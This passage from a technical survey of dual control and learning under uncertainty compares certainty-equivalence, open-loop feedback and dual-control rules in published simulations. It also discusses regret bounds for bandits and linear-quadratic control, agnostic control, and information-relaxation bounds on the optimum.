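3. Calculate how uncertain the controller would be at each later date along this path. Approximate the extra cost of that uncertainty by a quadratic, allowing later actions to respond to later observations.
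4. Repeat for other candidates, apply the cheapest, observe the result and start again.

The unknown-gain problem, y = θu + e with target r, shows what the approximation does. With two periods left, the approximate cost is

(mu − r)² + Pu² + r²P′/m² + 2

where P′ = P/(1 + Pu²). The first term is the deterministic part, the second is caution and the third is probing. The 2 is the unavoidable cost of the noise. The probing term is simple because the method assumes that the next action will be near r/m, where an error in the estimated gain is multiplied by r/m.

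With m = 1, P = 1 and r = 3, this formula gives a first action of 1.90, while the optimum is 1.75. If the controller then uses the cautious rule, which is optimal in the last period, the expected total cost is 9.52, compared with a minimum of 9.48 and 9.63 for the adaptive planner. But with m = 0.1, the formula gives 5.45 instead of 1.35, and the expected cost is 39.5 instead of 17.05. The method assumes a next action of 30, at which uncertainty about the gain would add greatly to the expected cost. A controller who was still unsure would choose a much smaller action, so the method greatly overstates the cost of remaining unsure.

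### The 1976 comparison

Bar-Shalom and Tse compared these rules on their two-period problem with an unknown gain b, and included two other learning algorithms, by Elizabeth MacRae and Gregory Chow. Each cost in the table is an average over 10,000 simulated runs. In every run, Bar-Shalom and Tse drew a true gain from the prior, so the averages estimate the expected cost that a Bayesian controller is designed to minimise.

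| Case | Certainty equivalence | Open-loop feedback | MacRae | Chow | Dual control | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.25 | 17.40 | 17.35 | 17.23 |
| II | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.53 | 13.10 | 12.65 | 12.50 |
| III | 18.47 | 14.55 | 14.63 | 14.55 | 15.07 | 14.54 |
| IV | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| V | 2.114 | 1.889 | 1.888 | 1.921 | 1.933 | 1.881 |
| VI | 1.563 | 1.414 | 1.411 | 1.467 | 1.422 | 1.411 |
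| VII | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.680 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

In case I, the penalty on acting is high, and even certainty equivalence gives a loss only about 5% above the optimum. Case II differs only in that the penalty is lower. There, the actions under certainty equivalence are more than twice as strong as they should be, and the loss is 37% above the optimum.

In case IV the prior mean of the gain is zero, and every rule except dual control prescribes no action in the first period. This yields no information about the gain, so these rules prescribe no action in the second period either. Dual control eliminates most of the avoidable loss, although its first action of 2.40 is well above the optimal 1.67.

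Bar-Shalom and Tse varied only the first action and used the optimal second action in every run. Their test therefore understates how much a controller would lose by using certainty equivalence in both periods.

### Why no rule won every case

Open-loop feedback, which does not probe, came within 0.5% of the optimum in five of the seven cases. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this partly to the short horizon, since what the first action reveals can improve only one later decision, and partly to accidental learning.

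Dual control can gain more from probing, but it introduces its own errors. It beat open-loop feedback only in case IV. It was the worst rule in case VII, where it chose a first action of 0.08 when the best was 0.85.

This failure comes from the quadratic approximation. If the controller knew b, the best second action in case VII would be proportional to −b/(0.2 + b²), where 0.2 is the weight on the cost of acting. At the prior mean, b = −0.5, this ratio is close to its peak, so a small change in b hardly changes the action, and the method assigns almost no value to learning b. But the prior variance is 0.5, so there is a 24% chance that b is positive, in which case the right action would have the opposite sign. The approximation doesn't capture this because it accounts only for small changes around the current estimate.

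Which rule comes closer to the optimum therefore depends on the case. Open-loop feedback correctly accounts for the whole spread of the belief but ignores future observations, while dual control allows for future observations but treats the spread as small. Dual control was slightly worse in most of the seven cases, but its largest excess over the optimum was 13%, compared with 37% for open-loop feedback.

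### Longer and larger simulations

With more periods, the benefit of early learning can be much larger. Tse tested dual control over 20 periods on the system with three state variables and six unknown parameters. The first task was to bring one state variable close to the value 20 by the final period, and the second was to bring all three close to given values.

| Controller | Average cost, first task | Average cost, second task | Computing time per run |
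|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 114 | 104 | 6 seconds |
| Dual control | 14 | 28 | 45 seconds |
| Controller who knows the parameters | 6 | 15 | 3 seconds |

Certainty equivalence did better on the harder task than on the easier one. Tse explains that the harder task forced the controller to act strongly earlier, which happened to improve its estimates. The dual controller also acted strongly near the start of the harder task, but it did so because its calculations accounted for the need for good estimates at the end.

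These results come from only 20 runs with one fixed set of true parameters. Four of the six parameters were at least two prior standard deviations from their prior means, so the controller's initial beliefs were unusually poor. The advantage could be much smaller when costs are averaged over systems drawn from the prior. The optimal cost is also unknown. It is presumably above 6 in the first task, but it is unclear how much of the gap between 6 and 14 a better rule could close.

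Klenske and Hennig revived the method for nonlinear systems. They compared it with certainty equivalence and with a controller that adds a bonus for reducing the variance of its estimates. The table gives average costs over 50 runs.

| Experiment | Parameters known | Certainty equivalence | Bonus for exploring | Dual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, two periods | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
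| Errors are free for a while, then costly | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| One parameter never matters | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Parameters may drift | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

In every experiment, the bonus controller did worse than a controller that did not explore deliberately. In the second experiment, a cart first had to stay still, then could move freely for a few periods, and finally had to follow a path closely. The dual controller waited for the free periods to experiment, while the bonus controller could not take them into account in advance and explored from the start. In the last experiment, the assumed drift made the estimate more uncertain over time, and the bonus controller kept disturbing the cart to refresh an estimate it no longer needed. A better-chosen bonus might have done less harm, but a bonus for reducing variance rewards knowledge whether or not it is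 useful.

### Bayesian reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act well from the results of its actions. Klenske and Hennig point out that the Bayesian version, in which the agent plans for how its beliefs will change, is the same problem as Feldbaum's dual control. Both have the same Bellman equation, which is hard to solve for the same reasons.

In *A Control Theory inspired Exploration Method for a Linear Bandit*, Gornet, Mo and Sinopoli (2025) study an agent that chooses a direction in space as its action. Its reward depends on how closely that direction lines up with a hidden state that keeps moving. The agent knows how the state moves but sees only noisy rewards. In the last period, it should point along its estimate of the state, and its expected reward is the length of that estimate. One period earlier, the action also affects how accurate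 the estimate will be, and a more accurate estimate is longer on average. Gornet and colleagues prove that control and learning already cannot be separated at this step, and that the problem generally has no closed-form solution.

Two proposed rules substitute for the full dynamic program by adding a bonus for information to each action's predicted reward. The first, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty, bases the bonus on how uncertain that reward is. The second bases it on how much the action would improve the estimate of the whole hidden state. Neither rule calculates what the information will be worth later. Which rule works better depends on the system, and a proposed measure predicts which one will suit it.

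### Regret and long-run guarantees

Another approach is to prove that a rule loses little in the long run, without computing the optimum. The usual measure is regret, the extra cost compared with a controller who knows the parameters from the start. Over T periods,

regret = expected cost over T periods − T × (lowest average cost when θ is known)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per period falls to zero.

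Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that if a rule does reasonably well on every bandit of a given type, its regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of periods, T. They also constructed rules that achieve this rate. With two arms whose payoffs are normal with variance 1 and whose means differ by Δ, the minimum regret is about (2/Δ) ln T. If Δ = 0.5, this is about 28 after 1,000 periods and 55 after a million.

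Regret grows so slowly because the worse arm is worse by a fixed amount. Once the decision maker is nearly sure which arm is worse, estimating its mean more precisely is no use. Occasional trials of that arm are enough to guard against a mistake.

In a linear system with unknown coefficients, the controller needs ever more precise estimates, because any error in them makes the action slightly wrong. It also has to depart from any fixed rule u = kx, which in x′ = fx + gu + e reveals only f + gk. Suppose it adds random noise with variance s² to every action. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, balance two losses, which up to constants are:

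- The noise costs s² per period, or Ts² in total.
- After T periods the squared error in the coefficients is about 1/(Ts²). The loss per period from using wrong coefficients is proportional to this, so over T periods it adds up to about 1/s².

The sum Ts² + 1/s² is smallest when s² = 1/√T, and with that choice regret grows like √T. For an earlier, more conservative controller, the known bound on the loss was proportional to the error rather than its square, so the same balancing gives only a T^(2/3) bound on regret.

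In *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, Simchowitz and Foster (2020) prove that cleverer exploration cannot in general achieve the logarithmic regret that some researchers had hoped for here. Almost any linear system has others near it that need different rules but that a controller cannot distinguish from it while using the first system's best rule. The controller has to depart from that rule to tell them apart, and on at least one of these systems its regret is of order √T. Simchowitz and Foster also show that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves this rate, with the best possible dependence on the number of states and inputs.

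The contrast with Lai and Robbins arises partly because their bound holds the bandit fixed as T grows. If the difference between the arms can be as small as 1/√T, a decision maker cannot reliably identify the better arm within T periods, and the worst-case regret for bandits is also of order √T.

### Good in the long run, poor at the start

In the unknown-gain problem, we can infer little about the first few periods from the long-run growth rate of regret. Suppose r and θ are nonzero and certainty equivalence has already brought the estimate close to θ. The action is then close to r/θ, so after t periods the variance of the estimate is about θ²/(r²t). An error d in the estimate moves the output off target by about rd/θ. The expected excess cost in period t is therefore about 1/t, so regret over T periods grows only like ln T.

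With a belief of m = 0.1 and P = 1 and a target of 3, the certainty-equivalent first action is 30, and its expected cost is 901, compared with 1 for a controller who knows θ. The later losses of 1/t would add up to only about 14 over a million periods. In the second period the expected cost is infinite, because the new estimate can fall arbitrarily close to zero and make the action arbitrarily large. A limit on the action or a penalty for acting would prevent the infinite expected cost, but a rule with an excellent long-run rate could still have a very high expected cost at first.

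Mania and colleagues' guarantee applies only when the errors in the coefficients are small enough. With moderate errors, the conservative controller can be safer. A certainty-equivalent controller with poor estimates may make the system unstable.

The constants in such guarantees can also be far too large to be useful. Simchowitz and Foster bound the excess average cost of certainty equivalence by 142p⁸ times the squared error in the coefficients, where p measures the size of the solution to the Riccati equation. In the simplest example, with f, g and both cost weights equal to 1, p is 1.618 and the bound is about 6,700 times the squared error. For small errors, a direct calculation gives an excess cost of at most about 2.3 times the squared error. The theorem correctly shows that the excess cost shrinks with the square of the error, but its bound is too loose to estimate that cost in this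 system.

A guarantee without a prior also leaves out what the controller knew at the start. An engineer who is nearly certain that a gain is positive can use that knowledge from the first period, but a long-run rate is the same with or without it.

Regret also includes losses that no learner could have avoided. In the two-period problem with m = 0, P = 1 and r = 3, the loss is 2 for a controller who knows θ, 17.82 for the optimal learner, and 20 for the adaptive planner. The adaptive planner's regret is therefore 18, but only 2.18 of this is avoidable. In Gornet and colleagues' problem, the hidden state keeps changing, and even the optimal rule's regret grows in proportion to T.

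### The smallest possible regret

Some controllers must perform well in the short run. In *Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics*, Carruth, Eggl, Fefferman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a pilot trying to land an aeroplane that has just lost a wing. They look for the rule with the smallest possible worst-case regret over a fixed period, with no prior over the unknown parameter, and call this agnostic control.

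Their system is a particle whose position q follows

dq = (aq + u)dt + dW

where a is unknown and W is random noise. The cost is the integral of q² + u² up to a fixed time. They measure regret in three ways: as the difference from the informed controller's cost, as the ratio to it, or as a ratio with a small constant added to the informed cost so that tiny costs do not matter. The companion paper *Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics in a Bounded Parameter Range* (2023) covers all three with one general definition.

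When a lies in a known range, the best agnostic rule is Bayesian. Carruth and colleagues prove that it is optimal for a particular prior on finitely many values of a, and that its regret is highest at exactly those values.

A one-period guessing problem shows why. Suppose the loss is (u − θ)² and θ can be anything from −1 to 1. The guess u = 0 has a worst-case regret of 1, at θ = −1 and θ = 1. It is also the best guess for a Bayesian who gives each of those two values probability ½. Under that prior, any other guess u has an average regret of 1 + u², which is more than 1. Its worst-case regret is at least this average, so it is also more than 1.

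Agnostic control therefore removes the need to choose a prior in advance, but it still requires finding the right prior and solving a Bayesian dynamic program. For the particle, the cost-to-go depends on q, time and two running totals that summarise the evidence about a. The theorem assumes that the resulting partial differential equation has a sufficiently smooth solution. Carruth and colleagues found numerical solutions that appear to satisfy this assumption, but did not prove it.

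*Controlling Unknown Linear Dynamics with Almost Optimal Regret* (Carruth, Eggl and colleagues, 2023) gives strategies for the case where a can be any real number. Their regret is within any chosen percentage of the smallest possible. The paper again reduces the problem to a Bayesian one with finitely many values of a. All these results concern one state variable and one unknown parameter.

### Diffusion limits for bandits

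Two rules can have the same rate of regret even if one has twice the regret of the other, so comparing rates does not show which is better. *Risk and Optimal Policies in Bandit Experiments* (Adusumilli, 2021) addresses this by approximating a long bandit problem with a continuous-time one that a computer can solve.

In the simplest version, an arm has an unknown mean reward, the alternative gives no reward, and the experiment lasts n periods. Adusumilli writes the arm's mean as μ/√n and keeps μ fixed as n grows, so with n = 10,000 and μ = 2, the mean is 0.02 per period. This scaling keeps the problem difficult. If the mean were much farther from zero, the decision maker would soon know whether to use the arm, and if it were much closer to zero, the choice would hardly matter.

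In the limit, three numbers describe the situation: the fraction t of the experiment that has passed, the fraction q of all periods in which the decision maker has pulled the arm, and the rewards so far divided by √n, called x. Let V be the lowest expected regret from now on, and write E for averages under the current belief. Then

∂V/∂t + E[max(μ, 0)] + min{0, −E[μ] + LV} = 0

where LV = ∂V/∂q + E[μ]∂V/∂x + ½σ²∂²V/∂x², and σ² is the variance of a single reward. LV is the expected change in future regret that comes from pulling the arm. The decision maker should pull it when the expected reward E[μ] is at least LV. An arm with a negative expected reward can therefore be worth pulling if the information lowers future regret by enough. Once the decision maker stops, the belief no longer changes, and they should never start again.

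Adusumilli shows that the same equation applies in the limit when rewards are not normal, because the total of many small rewards behaves like a normal variable. The belief then reduces to a few numbers, even if it has no fixed form in the original problem. With several arms, the equation's variables are time and two numbers for each arm, so it also becomes harder to solve as arms are added.

The solution is a benchmark for popular rules such as Thompson sampling, which draws one possible set of payoffs at random from the belief and chooses the arm that would be best if those payoffs were true. Thompson sampling's worst-case regret grows at the best possible rate, √n, but Adusumilli finds that its expected regret is often twice that of the optimal rule. The approximation requires a large n, so it is less useful for the very short problems in which early mistakes matter most.

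### Limiting the loss when the optimum is unknown

When no such limit is available, one can still bound the optimum from both sides. Simulating any rule gives a value that the optimum must equal or beat, and information relaxation gives a bound on the other side. *Information Relaxation and Dual Formulation of Controlled Markov Diffusions* (Ye and Zhou, 2013) reviews the method for ordinary dynamic programs and extends it to continuous time.

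An upper bound on the optimum comes from a relaxed problem in which the decision maker sees the future but is penalized for using it. One simulates all the random events in advance, finds the actions that maximize reward minus the penalty, and averages the result over many simulations. The penalty must average zero or less for any rule that does not use advance information. Such a rule then does at least as well in the relaxed problem as in the real one, so the relaxed optimum cannot be below the real optimum.

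In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky option, for example, the best plan is worth 1.02 and playing safe twice is worth 1.00. Suppose only the 1.00 is known, and let the decision maker see in advance whether a first trial of the risky option would succeed. Payoffs are still the expected ones under the current belief.

- If the trial would succeed, which has probability 0.475, trying the risky option twice is worth 0.475 + 0.595 = 1.07.
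- If it would fail, playing safe twice is better and is worth 1.00.

The average is 1.033. Without solving the original problem, one can conclude that playing safe twice loses at most 0.033.

Penalizing the use of hindsight tightens the bound. The ideal penalty is the value of the next state minus the value expected before seeing it. After a trial, the next period is worth 0.595 if the trial succeeded and 0.5 if it failed, or 0.545 on average. The penalty therefore subtracts 0.05 from the decision maker's total when the trial will succeed and adds 0.045 when it will fail. Trying the risky option first is then worth 1.02 in either case, exactly the true optimum, so knowing the outcome in advance no longer has any value.

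Calculating the ideal penalty requires the value function, which is unknown. Ye and Zhou explain that in practice one builds the penalty from an approximate value function or a reasonable rule. The approximation can be rough. In this example, a penalty half the ideal size gives a bound of 1.021, so playing safe loses at most 0.021. The true loss is 0.02.

Ye and Zhou apply the bounds to an investor facing partly predictable returns and report that they came close to the values of simulated strategies. Learning problems can be harder to bound. The hindsight problem contains no randomness, but it still has the belief as a state variable, and with a continuous action it can have several local optima. A search that stops at one that isn't the global optimum underestimates the value of hindsight, so the result may not be a valid bound.
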